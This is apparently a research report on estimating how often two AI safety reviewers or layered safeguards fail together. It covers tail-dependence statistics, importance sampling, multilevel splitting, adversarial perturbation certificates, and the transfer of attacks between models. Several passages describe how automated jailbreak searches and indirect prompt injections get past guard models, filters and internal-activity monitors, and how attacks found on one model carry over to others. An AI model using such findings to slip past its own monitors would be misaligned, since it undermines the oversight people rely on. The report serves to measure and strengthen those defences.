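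A better forecasting method can't help if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. On its own, this objective can reward dangerous behaviour. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a risk score.

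In the main language-model experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a navigation task with rare traps, however, ordinary training for better performance improved the forecast about as much as the new method did.

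The results on the toxic prompts were weaker. The first training runs made the models output mostly asterisks. A gentler version kept the model usable and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, reducing the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. Even if training made the tail of each of two reviewers' scores predictable, it would not show how often their highest scores occur on the same inputs.

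### The coefficient of tail dependence, η

The simplest way to extend the method of Jones and colleagues to two systems is to treat them as one. If reviewers A and B decide separately, and each one's verdicts vary somewhat at random, the probability that both miss a given harmful action is the product of their elicitation probabilities. A tester could use this product as the score in the method. But this doesn't work if B can see A's verdict, and it requires an actual probability for each reviewer, not a score that merely tends to be higher for more dangerous actions.

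A more general method needs only ranks. It comes from Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*. First, the tester puts both reviewers' scores on a common scale by converting each to its rarity. An action in the top 1% of A's scores has a rarity of 100 for A, and an action in the top 4% of B's scores has a rarity of 25 for B. If these are the same action, its joint rarity T is the smaller number, 25, because the action is in the top 1/25 for both reviewers. The tester then studies how quickly the share of actions with a high T falls:

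P(T > x) = L(x) · x^(−1/η).

Here η is the coefficient of tail dependence, a number between 0 and 1, and L is a function that changes slowly for large x. Despite the similar name, η is different from the tail dependence coefficient λ. η gives information about how quickly joint extremes become rarer, which λ does not do when it is zero, as *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) points out.

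When λ is positive, η is 1. If each reviewer then misses a tenth as often, joint misses also become about ten times rarer, so q hardly changes. When the reviewers are independent, η is 1/2, and the same improvement makes joint misses 100 times rarer. When η is between 1/2 and 1, reviewers miss together more often than independent ones would, but q still falls towards zero as they become more reliable. For a Gaussian copula, η is (1 + ρ)/2. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) applies the coefficient to daily share returns, and its estimates suggest an η of 1 for the banks JP Morgan and Citibank.

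If the joint failure rate is r₀ at a threshold that each system exceeds with probability p₀, the rate at a rarer threshold p is approximately

r ≈ r₀ · (p/p₀)^(1/η).

The approximation has some error because it treats L as constant. For a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, η is 0.75. Starting from the true q of 0.13 at a failure rate of 1 in 100, the formula predicts a q of 0.006 at a failure rate of 1 in a million, while the true value is about 0.004.

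*Bivariate tail estimation* (Draisma, Drees and colleagues, 2004) analyses the mathematical properties of two common methods for estimating η. Both use only the m highest values of T. The Hill estimator is the average of log(T/T*) over these values, where T* is the next highest value. The other method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible formula for the upper tail, by maximum likelihood. In large samples with η below 1, the standard error is η/√m for the Hill estimate and (1 + η)/√m for the maximum-likelihood estimate.

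### A worked example

Suppose that A and B record a risk score for each of 10,000 harmful actions. Each reviewer has 500 actions in its top 5%, and 100 actions are in the top 5% for both. Independent reviewers would share about 25. If the Hill estimate from these 100 actions is 0.75, its standard error is 0.075, and the 95% confidence interval for η runs from 0.60 to 0.90. Applying the formula from r₀ = 0.01 and p₀ = 0.05 gives these joint miss rates:

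| η | Joint misses per million actions, if each reviewer misses 1 in 1,000 | Joint misses per billion actions, if each reviewer misses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 54 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 130 | 60 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

For reviewers that each miss 1 action in 1,000, the near-failures put q between 0.015 and 0.13, whereas A's ten actual misses could only show that q was probably below 0.26. But at 1 miss in a million, the same two values of η give joint rates that differ by a factor of 400. The gap widens because η appears in the exponent, so an error in η matters more the further the tester extrapolates.

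The width of the interval also depends on the estimator. If the maximum-likelihood estimate were also 0.75, its standard error would be 0.175 and its interval would run from 0.41 to 1.09. That range would be consistent with both independent reviewers and reviewers whose q never falls.

### Small samples

In simulations with known answers, both estimators often performed poorly. Draisma and colleagues drew 250 samples of 1,000 observations from each of four joint distributions. The Hill estimator tended to be too low when η was high, and its bias grew as they used more of the data. For one distribution with an η of 1, the average Hill estimate fell from 0.93 with the top 40 values to 0.84 with the top 120. A standard test based on those 120 values wrongly rejected tail dependence in about 80% of the samples. The maximum-likelihood estimator was less sensitive to the number of values, but it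 varied more from sample to sample. It failed to rule out an η of 1 in more than a third of the samples when applied to the top 80 values from a normal distribution whose true η was 0.8.

Draisma and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the probability of a joint event whose true probability was 1 in 100,000. For the normal distribution, the median prediction was zero. The error came from the separate estimates of how far each variable's own tail extends, not from η. These estimates often implied that neither variable could reach the failure threshold. When the researchers first transformed the variables to make their tails easier to estimate, the median prediction was still too low, by a factor of about 3 to 185.

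Assuming that η is 1 can greatly exaggerate the risk. For a distribution with an η of 0.5, the median prediction under that assumption was 12 to 84 times the true probability. A company that relied on such an estimate might reject a second reviewer that would be very useful.

Testers who can count each reviewer's own failures don't have to estimate each reviewer's tail, which removes the problem that caused the zero predictions. The main difficulty is then modelling the dependence between the tails. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) finds in simulations that modelling this dependence accurately matters more than specifying the individual distributions precisely.

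Long records are not always enough to determine η either. Draisma and colleagues analysed wave heights and water levels recorded every three hours from 1979 to 1991 off the Dutch coast, where high waves and high water together can threaten a sea wall. An earlier study had assumed tail dependence. One of their three estimators gave results consistent with that assumption. The maximum-likelihood estimator pointed to asymptotic independence, and so did the Hill estimator when it used only the most extreme storms. Draisma and colleagues judged asymptotic independence more plausible, based on how the estimators had performed in simulations.

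### More than two systems

For a group of reviewers, T can be the smallest of their rarities, so it is high only when every reviewer is close to failure. The resulting η describes the all-fail rate directly. However, few actions will have high scores from all ten members of a group, so this estimate needs a larger sample than one for a pair.

*Estimating probabilities of multivariate failure sets based on pairwise tail dependence coefficients* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2026) instead models the whole group using the tail dependence of each pair. Several independent shocks affect each variable to different degrees, and the largest effect sets the variable's value. The model can estimate the probability of combinations that never occur in the data. Kiriliouk and Zhou apply it to share returns and wind speeds.

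This approach would have two weaknesses for AI reviewers. First, different versions of the model can match the same pair data but give different rates of whole-group failure, which is the problem described earlier. Second, if λ is zero for every pair, the model treats the variables as independent. For the two reviewers with a Gaussian copula and ρ = 0.5, assuming independence would understate the joint miss rate by a factor of 54.

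### Do the assumptions hold for AI systems?

Work on AI models has so far considered one model at a time. Chen's comparison of 67 language models comes closest to a joint analysis, but it uses records of right and wrong answers, which do not show how close a model came to failing. A first estimate of η should be possible because Schwarzer and Niekum scored eleven models on the same collection of toxic prompts. Using that estimate to predict severe joint failures would require three assumptions.

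**Both systems need a meaningful risk score.** Language models can often provide one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it is harmful, can therefore show differences between requests that a single answer would miss. Small probabilities take many answers to measure, though. With 100 answers per request, a tester can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million, because both will usually produce no harmful answers.

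Scores that take less compute can mean different things for different systems. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. A model that tends to phrase the same instructions differently would look safer than it is. Converting scores to ranks puts the models on the same scale but does not correct this error. Some safeguards have no natural score. Yang's rule layer only checks whether an action contains a forbidden pattern, so it produces no near-failures to extrapolate.

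**Extrapolation assumes that the observed pattern continues beyond the data.** *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) describes the winning method in a 2025 contest to estimate how often three extreme rainfall events would occur in 50 runs of a climate model. The paper argues that a model that fits well above a moderate threshold may still give the wrong frequencies for much rarer events. A higher threshold reduces this risk but leaves fewer observations.

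Testers can check the pattern only within the range of their data. In the worked example, they could use the formula to predict how many of the 10,000 actions will be in the top 0.5% for both reviewers. The expected number is about 2 if η is 0.60, 5 if it is 0.75 and 10 if it is 1. A count of five would fit all three values reasonably well, and the reviewers' actual failures are rarer still.

**The sample must include every important common cause.** This assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new disguise deceives both reviewers and appears in 1 of every 10,000 harmful actions. A test of 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, the extrapolated joint rate would remain at 54 per million (interval 15 to 130), but the true rate would be about 154. Each reviewer's own miss rate would rise by only a tenth. Even if the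 test contained one disguised action, the Hill estimate would rise by at most 0.06, and the forecast would rise only to about 80 per million.

Comparing test inputs with real ones may not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme values. Chen's mathematics results suggest this is a practical concern. If the excess joint failures in those results came from a separate group of nearly impossible problems, a smooth curve fitted to the easier problems would also miss them.

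Risk scores for individual inputs also can't predict outages at a shared provider. For separate deployments, a tester could instead use each firm's monthly losses, which would include the effects of outages. But the worst tenth of a three-year record is only three or four months.

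## Can adversarial stress campaigns yield a probability of joint failure?

A stress campaign is a test programme that searches for inputs likely to cause failure, or includes far more of them than real use does, so testers don't have to wait for rare kinds of input to turn up by chance. A campaign can yield a probability of joint failure, but only for the kinds of input it covers, and only if the testers know how often those inputs occur in deployment.

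Many campaigns aim only to show that a failure is possible. If testers find one harmful action that gets past both A and B, they have disproved the claim that B catches everything A misses, and the company can fix the weakness, but they still don't know how often such failures happen in deployment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about searches for inputs that defeat language models, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) says that such automated searches forfeit "the probabilistic interpretation". The raw failure count doesn't give the rate either, because it depends on how hard the testers searched. If both reviewers miss 8 of 1,000 actions that testers chose for their difficulty, it doesn't follow that the joint miss rate in deployment is 0.8%.

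### Importance sampling

Importance sampling converts such a count into a deployment rate by giving each test case a weight. Let f(x) be the probability of input x in deployment and g(x) its probability in the campaign. Let J(x) be 1 if both systems fail on x and 0 otherwise. With n cases drawn from the campaign, the estimated joint failure rate is

r ≈ (1/n) × the sum of J(x) · f(x)/g(x) over the n cases.

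An input that is 100 times as common in the campaign as in deployment therefore gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is correct on average as long as g(x) is above zero for every deployment input that makes both systems fail.

Suppose hard cases make up 0.1% of the harmful actions in deployment. The testers give the reviewers 1,000 hard cases and 10,000 ordinary ones. Hard cases are one eleventh of the campaign, so each has a weight of 0.001 × 11, or 0.011. Both reviewers miss the same eight hard cases and no ordinary case. The estimated probability that both miss a harmful action in deployment is 8 × 0.011 / 11,000, or 8 in a million. This equals the 0.8% of hard cases that both missed multiplied by the 0.1% of harmful actions that are hard cases.

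Random testing would need about a million harmful actions to produce eight such joint misses. The Clopper–Pearson interval for eight misses in 1,000 cases is 0.35% to 1.6%, so the hard cases contribute between 3.5 and 16 joint misses per million actions. Even the lower figure is above the 1 in a million expected from independent reviewers. The testers can therefore reject independence, which they could not do with the original test of 10,000 actions.

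The reviewers still have no useful upper limit on the joint failure rate. Ordinary cases make up 99.9% of deployment, and with no joint miss in 10,000 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, nearly 40 times the 8 in a million estimated from the hard cases. B may miss anywhere from about 0.4% to 30% of what A misses. One joint miss among the ordinary cases, with a weight of 1.1, would have raised the estimate from 8 to 108 in a million. Testing more hard cases would not lower the bound for ordinary cases. To bring that bound down to 8 in a million, the reviewers would have to check about 375,000 ordinary cases without a joint miss.

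The 0.1% is also an estimate. If the company based it on ten hard cases among 10,000 real actions, the true share could be from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the contribution from 4 to 15 in a million, even if the 0.8% were exact. The share can also change. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the proportion of hostile users as adjustable when estimating how often a language model will break its safety policy. If hard cases came only from hostile users and those users became ten times as common, the contribution would rise to 80 in a million even if neither reviewer changed.

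Precision also depends on which joint failures the testers find. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for this that holds for any event, including "both fail". Let s be the share of campaign cases that are joint failures. Let D measure how far the mix of joint failures in the campaign differs from the mix in deployment (it is a chi-square divergence, and is zero when the two mixes are identical). The variance of the estimate, divided by r², is

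(1 − s + D) / (ns).

If half the cases were joint failures and D were zero, 100 cases would be enough to estimate r with a standard error of 10%. At a joint rate of 8 in a million, random sampling would need 12.5 million cases for the same precision. But a campaign that concentrates on the failures that are easiest to find can have a high s and a very large D. If testers sample one disguise heavily and another hardly at all, most campaigns will contain no example of the second disguise and their estimates will be too low. Occasionally a campaign will include an example with a huge weight, which will make its estimate far too high. Yang and colleagues warn that testers cannot rule out this problem by checking the weights of the failures they have already found.

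### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For two reviewers, let S be the risk score of whichever one is further from failure, measured relative to its own failure threshold. Both reviewers fail exactly when S reaches zero. If the levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K rise towards L_K = 0, then

r = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K given S ≥ L_K₋₁).

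Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the usual procedure, which for this event would be:

1. Draw a sample of inputs from the deployment distribution and calculate S for each.
2. Set the first level so that a fixed share of the inputs, such as a tenth, lies above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and change the copies at random. Reject any change that takes S back below the level, and accept the others at rates that preserve the proportions of the deployment distribution.
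4. Repeat with higher levels until many of the inputs defeat both reviewers, then multiply the shares.

If five levels each keep a tenth of the inputs, and 80% of the final sample make both reviewers fail, the joint rate is 8 in a million. Wang and colleagues calculate that random sampling needs about 10 million cases to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%, while splitting needs about 100,000, with 20,000 at each level.

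Splitting depends on a graded score, and many serious failures do not have one. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. It is clear whether the agent deleted the data, but there may be no natural measure of how close it came to doing so.

The method can also miss failures that small changes do not lead to. If a complete disguise deceives both reviewers but half a disguise makes them more suspicious, the intermediate levels would lead the search away from the complete disguise. Yang and colleagues report a related difficulty with the method of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which also explores by small changes. In their comparison, that method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

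### Results on AI systems

Researchers applied these methods to simulated driving and control before language models. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling on a simulated automated car, and Uesato and colleagues used it on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Well-trained agents fail too rarely to show which situations are dangerous, so Uesato's team learned this from the failures of weaker versions of the same agent. Webb and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to image classifiers in 2019.

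In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four estimation methods on three very small language models and eight artificial input distributions, where the estimates could be checked against known probabilities. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next word or word fragment was one particular item. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find items with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. Two versions of importance sampling did better than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and all four did better than random sampling.

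Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can be used to estimate their probability if testers can calculate the weights. Wu and Hilton could do so in their experiments because they had defined the input distributions themselves. A company does not know f(x) for the actions its reviewers will see. It can estimate the shares of broad categories, as in the example of the hard cases, but not the probability of each input.

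Eshra and colleagues address this by using a separate language model to help define a reference distribution of prompts. They then use splitting to estimate how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. The method requires only the model's responses, so they could test two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as ten open ones. It needed as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the reference distribution, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as failure rates in deployment.

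Importance sampling also fails if the search finds nothing. Parulekar and Liu note that it often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's setting. Their version of splitting, which works on a model's internal activity, avoids many of these zeros. It was more accurate than the best earlier method on two of the three small models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A company deciding whether to rely on a second reviewer might reasonably prefer overestimates.

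Other studies hold the input fixed and estimate how often a model's randomly varying answers will be harmful. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model and reweighted them to correct for the difference. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate that is accurate for one wording may be far off for another.

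Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged a factor of about 16. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building a second one, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

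*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that coverage matters. To make failures common enough to count in models trained to write secure code, the researchers reversed the training's effect on each model's word probabilities and kept going in the same direction, past the original model. They then estimated the much lower failure rates of the original and trained models, either by reweighting the altered model's failures or by extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, which could go wrong in only one way. For longer pieces of code, which could go wrong in several ways, it was sometimes far off because the altered model did not reproduce every kind of failure. Extrapolation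 avoided the largest errors.

All these studies estimate the failures of one model at a time. In principle, the input-based methods are simple to extend to two reviewers. The testers change the event to "both fail" and keep the same weights, because the weights depend only on the input. For a fixed input and reviewers that decide separately, the testers could again multiply the two miss probabilities, but two estimates that are each within a factor of three give a product that is only within a factor of nine. The testers would still have to average over the actions in deployment, including the rare ones that matter most.

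### Behaviours, inputs and assembled systems

Attackers adapt to the safeguards they face, which makes it easy for testers to measure the wrong quantity. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three things that a campaign against several safeguards can measure:

- *Shared vulnerable behaviours.* Testers attack each safeguard separately and ask whether the same harmful behaviours get past both.
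- *Joint failure on one input.* Both safeguards see the same input, and testers count how often both let it through. This is the joint failure rate r.
- *Failure of the assembled system.* Testers attack the complete system with every safeguard running.

None of these predicts the others. Suppose an attacker can get a harmful request past A with one wording and past B with another. Both safeguards are vulnerable to that request, but if B stops the first wording and A stops the second, neither wording gets past both. An attacker who faces the complete system will look for a third wording that gets past both. One safeguard may also change the text that the next one receives, so the complete system can fail more or less often than we would expect from the separate tests.

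Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a text filter, two detectors that monitor the model's internal activity, and a guard model (a separate language model that classifies requests and answers). They tested 100 harmful behaviours and ran an automated search three independent times against each safeguard.

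In the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, error correlations across behaviours ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search against the model without safeguards had a similar correlation, 0.62 on average, so these figures alone do not show that the safeguards share strong weaknesses. The highest pair exceeded this control by only 0.026, while the three estimates of the control differed by up to 0.094. Much of the agreement arose because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, and adjusting for this reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment could not attribute their shared failures to any particular pairing.

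A single control comparison can be misleading. On Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, three control comparisons between runs gave correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. No pair of safeguards had a correlation above the first value. Eight pairs exceeded the average of all three, but none by more than the scatter among the control values.

Results for joint failure on the same input need a different control. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 inputs, the text filter and one of the detectors had an error correlation of 1, and neither blocked any input. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model, so their correlation with each other showed that both were inactive against these inputs, not that they shared a subtle blind spot. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

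Alotaibi and Ahmed used separate tests of each safeguard to predict the complete system's failure rate. Their prediction was the share of behaviours for which every safeguard had failed on its own, and they compared it with the measured rate.

| System | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
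| Llama-2, six safeguards without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The predictions were too low in the first two rows, and the third had too few failures to tell. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and none let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. These rates come from determined attacks on small, old models, so they can't be used to estimate r in a current deployment. But they do show that testing the parts of a system can't replace testing the complete system.

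Results also depended heavily on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attempts from one kind of automated search and 19% from another, although the second search tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. The other six safeguards did the opposite, letting through 65–75% of attempts from the first search and 7–24% from the second. If the reviewers' joint miss rate on hard cases were as sensitive to the choice of attacker as the guard model's miss rate, a different attacker could raise those cases' contribution from 8 to about 50 in a million.

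Reweighting stress-test results by importance sampling requires a fixed deployment distribution, but attackers choose their inputs and can change them once they learn what the safeguards have in common. Testers can still estimate a joint failure rate for a specified adversary. To combine several such rates into one, they would also need to know how often each kind of adversary will attack.

### Simulated stress

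Testers of separate deployments would have to simulate an outage at a shared provider, because they cannot subject a thousand firms to a real one. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, ask what simulated stress scenarios must preserve to give the right probabilities. They study financial losses, which are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are relatively common.

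They prove that the scenarios give the right probabilities of joint extreme losses, as the losses grow, if and only if they reproduce the limiting tail measure. This measure describes how quickly large values become rarer and which risk factors become large together. Matching each factor separately is not enough. For the 1,000 firms, a simulator that gave each one the correct failure rate but drew the failures independently would practically never produce a month in which all of them fail.

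Gupta and Deo also propose a generator that learns from moderate extremes. It separates each observation into an overall size and a direction, where the direction records the relative sizes of the different losses. The analyst trains a generative model on the directions of all observations above a moderate threshold t. New sizes come from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a size above t also exceeds a higher value z is

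(t/z)^s.

The tail index s determines how quickly large losses become rarer as they increase in size. With s = 2, 1% of the sizes above the threshold are more than ten times the threshold. Multiplying a new size by a new direction gives an artificial scenario that may be far more severe than anything in the data.

The heavy-tailed theory in effect assumes that λ is above zero, which nobody has established for AI failures. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026), a companion paper by Gupta and Deo, extends the method to lighter tails, including those of the normal distribution, but there the accuracy guarantee covers only the logarithm of the probability. This guarantee is weak for a safety decision because a large error in the probability can be a small error in its logarithm. If the true probability is 1 in a million and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is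 ten times too high, but the logarithms differ by only a sixth.

According to the companion paper, the method may also fail if different mechanisms dominate at different levels of severity. This is plausible for AI services, where moderate losses might come mostly from local faults at single firms and the largest from outages at a shared provider. A generator trained on the moderate losses would then model firms as failing separately.

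In reverse stress testing, testers start from a severe outcome and look for the combination of conditions that would most plausibly cause it. Gupta and Deo define this as the scenario with the highest probability density among all those that produce the outcome. For the two reviewers, testers would look for the most likely kind of harmful action that gets past both. This could help them decide where to aim a campaign, but it does not give r, because the most likely cause may account for only a small share of joint failures.

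### The danger of provoking failures

Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling and splitting cause many failures by design, and that severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. They give this as a reason to extrapolate from risk scores instead.

The importance of the objection depends on what happens when a system fails. Reviewers can judge recorded actions that nobody carries out, so their joint misses in a test need not harm anyone. The danger is greater for an agent with access to real systems, and for methods that involve building a less safe version of a model, which someone could steal or misuse.

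Testers can sometimes use a harmless substitute, as Schwarzer and Niekum did when they had a model guard a password instead of dangerous information. Testers who do this have to assume that the systems would fail together as often when the danger is real.

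## What does worst-case perturbation testing show about joint failure?

In worst-case perturbation testing, testers take one input at a time and look for any small change, or perturbation, that causes a failure, however rarely that change would occur by chance. In a stress campaign, they instead estimate how often systems fail on a given mix of inputs. Perturbation results can show whether an attacker could defeat two systems at once, but they put a bound on the joint failure rate in deployment only under strong assumptions.

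### The joint vulnerable fraction

The tester first decides which changes to an input to allow. This could be a limit on how much each pixel's brightness may change in an image, or on how many words may differ in a text. An input is jointly vulnerable if at least one allowed change makes both systems fail. The joint vulnerable fraction, v_AB, is the share of inputs that are jointly vulnerable. The single fractions, v_A and v_B, are the shares of inputs for which some allowed change makes A or B fail, respectively.

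A change that defeats both systems also defeats each one, so v_AB is at most the smaller of v_A and v_B. But v_AB can be zero even when v_A and v_B are both 1. Suppose a change is a number between −1 and 1, and at every input A fails when the change is above 0.5 and B fails when it is below −0.5. Some change defeats each system, but no single change defeats both. The lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bound does not apply to v_AB because two systems can be vulnerable at the same input without being vulnerable to the same change.

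The size limit matters too. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures the share of directions of change that lower every model's confidence at once. Suppose that each of two systems loses confidence at a steady rate around an input, and that a change of length d in its own most damaging direction is just enough to defeat it. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the shortest change that defeats both has length

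d / cos(θ/2).

If two models each have a flat decision boundary at distance d from an input, the shortest change that crosses both boundaries has length d when the directions to them coincide, about 1.4d when the directions are at right angles, and 2d when they are 120 degrees apart. If the directions are exactly opposite, no change can cross both. A joint-failure fraction measured at one size limit can therefore be much too low for an attacker who can make larger changes.

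### Searches and certificates

If a search finds an allowed change that defeats both systems, the input is jointly vulnerable. If it finds none, one may still exist, so the share of inputs with a known joint failure is a lower bound on v_AB. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change defeats both systems, so the share of inputs without a certificate is an upper bound on v_AB.

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, compared the two approaches on small image classifiers. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to recognise clothing. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the same change to an image could make both networks wrong, using 200 images and six limits on the size of the change. They used three search methods and a verifier, a program that either finds such a change or proves that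 none exists.

| Images | Checks | Joint errors found by the best search | Joint errors found by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 54,000 | 5,574 (10%) | 16,826 (31%) |
| Clothing | 54,000 | 22,129 (41%) | 33,152 (61%) |

The best search missed two thirds of the joint errors on digits. The verifier ran out of time on about 1% of the digit checks, so the true joint error rate on digits is between about 31% and 32%. These percentages do not describe digits in general, because the researchers chose only images of zeros that all ten networks classified correctly.

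The test also revealed differences between networks that ordinary accuracy did not. The ten digit networks had the same design and were all between 96.3% and 96.6% accurate. At one limit on perturbation size, however, the average joint vulnerable fraction between a network and the other four members of its group ranged from about 1% to 12%, depending on the network. When Amir and colleagues replaced one of the worst members of a group with a better one, the group resisted perturbations more often, while its ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

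Certifying each system separately can give a needlessly high upper bound. If both systems are breakable at an input, neither can have its own certificate there, even if no single change defeats both. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, solve the corresponding problem for one network that receives two inputs with the same change. The same reasoning works for two networks that receive one input:

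1. For each system, calculate a safety margin that is positive when the system is right.
2. Find a simple linear formula that never exceeds the true margin for any allowed change.
3. Find the change that makes the larger of the two formulas as small as possible.
4. If the result is still positive, at least one system is right under every allowed change.

For example, let the change δ range from −1 to 1, and let the formulas be 0.5 − δ for A and 0.5 + δ for B. Each can fall to −0.5, so neither system has a certificate of its own. But the larger of the two is always at least 0.5, so the systems cannot both fail.

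*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes differential verification, which certifies that two networks give similar outputs on the same input. If such a certificate proved that two redundant reviewers, A and B, always give the same verdict, then q would be 1 and B would add no protection.

Certificates are hardest to obtain for the systems that matter most. Verification gets exponentially harder as networks grow, and 35% of Amir and colleagues' checks on groups of five small digit networks were unfinished after 24 hours. Another method certifies image classifiers by adding random noise to the pixels, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that such noise has no clear equivalent for text, and proposes randomly removing parts of the user's query instead. For pairs of large language models,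 testers mostly have to rely on searches, which give only lower bounds.

### From the fraction to a deployment rate

An upper bound on v_AB is also an upper bound on the joint failure rate if the tested inputs are a random sample of those in deployment and all the noise and disguises that the systems encounter stay within the allowed changes. Sampling error remains even then, so if a tester could certify all 10,000 harmful actions in the original test, up to 3 in 10,000 other actions could still be jointly vulnerable by the rule of three.

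A lower bound on v_AB is much less informative about deployment. An input counts as vulnerable even if only one change in a billion defeats both systems, and ordinary noise might never produce that change. v_AB matters when an attacker is searching for such a change. Suppose v_AB is 0.3 for reviewers A and B, and 1 in 10,000 harmful actions comes from an attacker who can find the right change. These attacks alone would get 30 in every million harmful actions past both reviewers, compared with 1 in a million if the reviewers failed independently. As with reweighting stress-test results, the estimate depends on a frequency that the test does not measure.

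### Do perturbations found on one model defeat another?

A perturbation transfers if it was found on one model and also defeats another. The transfer rate from A to B is the conditional failure rate q under an attack aimed at A. If a search finds perturbations that defeat A on 40% of inputs, and half of them also defeat B, then v_AB is at least 20%. It could be higher, because an attacker who targets both models may find perturbations that this search missed.

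Researchers first observed transfer in image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation to papers from 2014 and 2016, and credits Tramèr and colleagues (2017) with identifying conditions that produce it in simple models. *TRS* (2021) proved upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend partly on how similar the two models' most damaging directions are.

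*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to manipulate AI agents through instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 language models, 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

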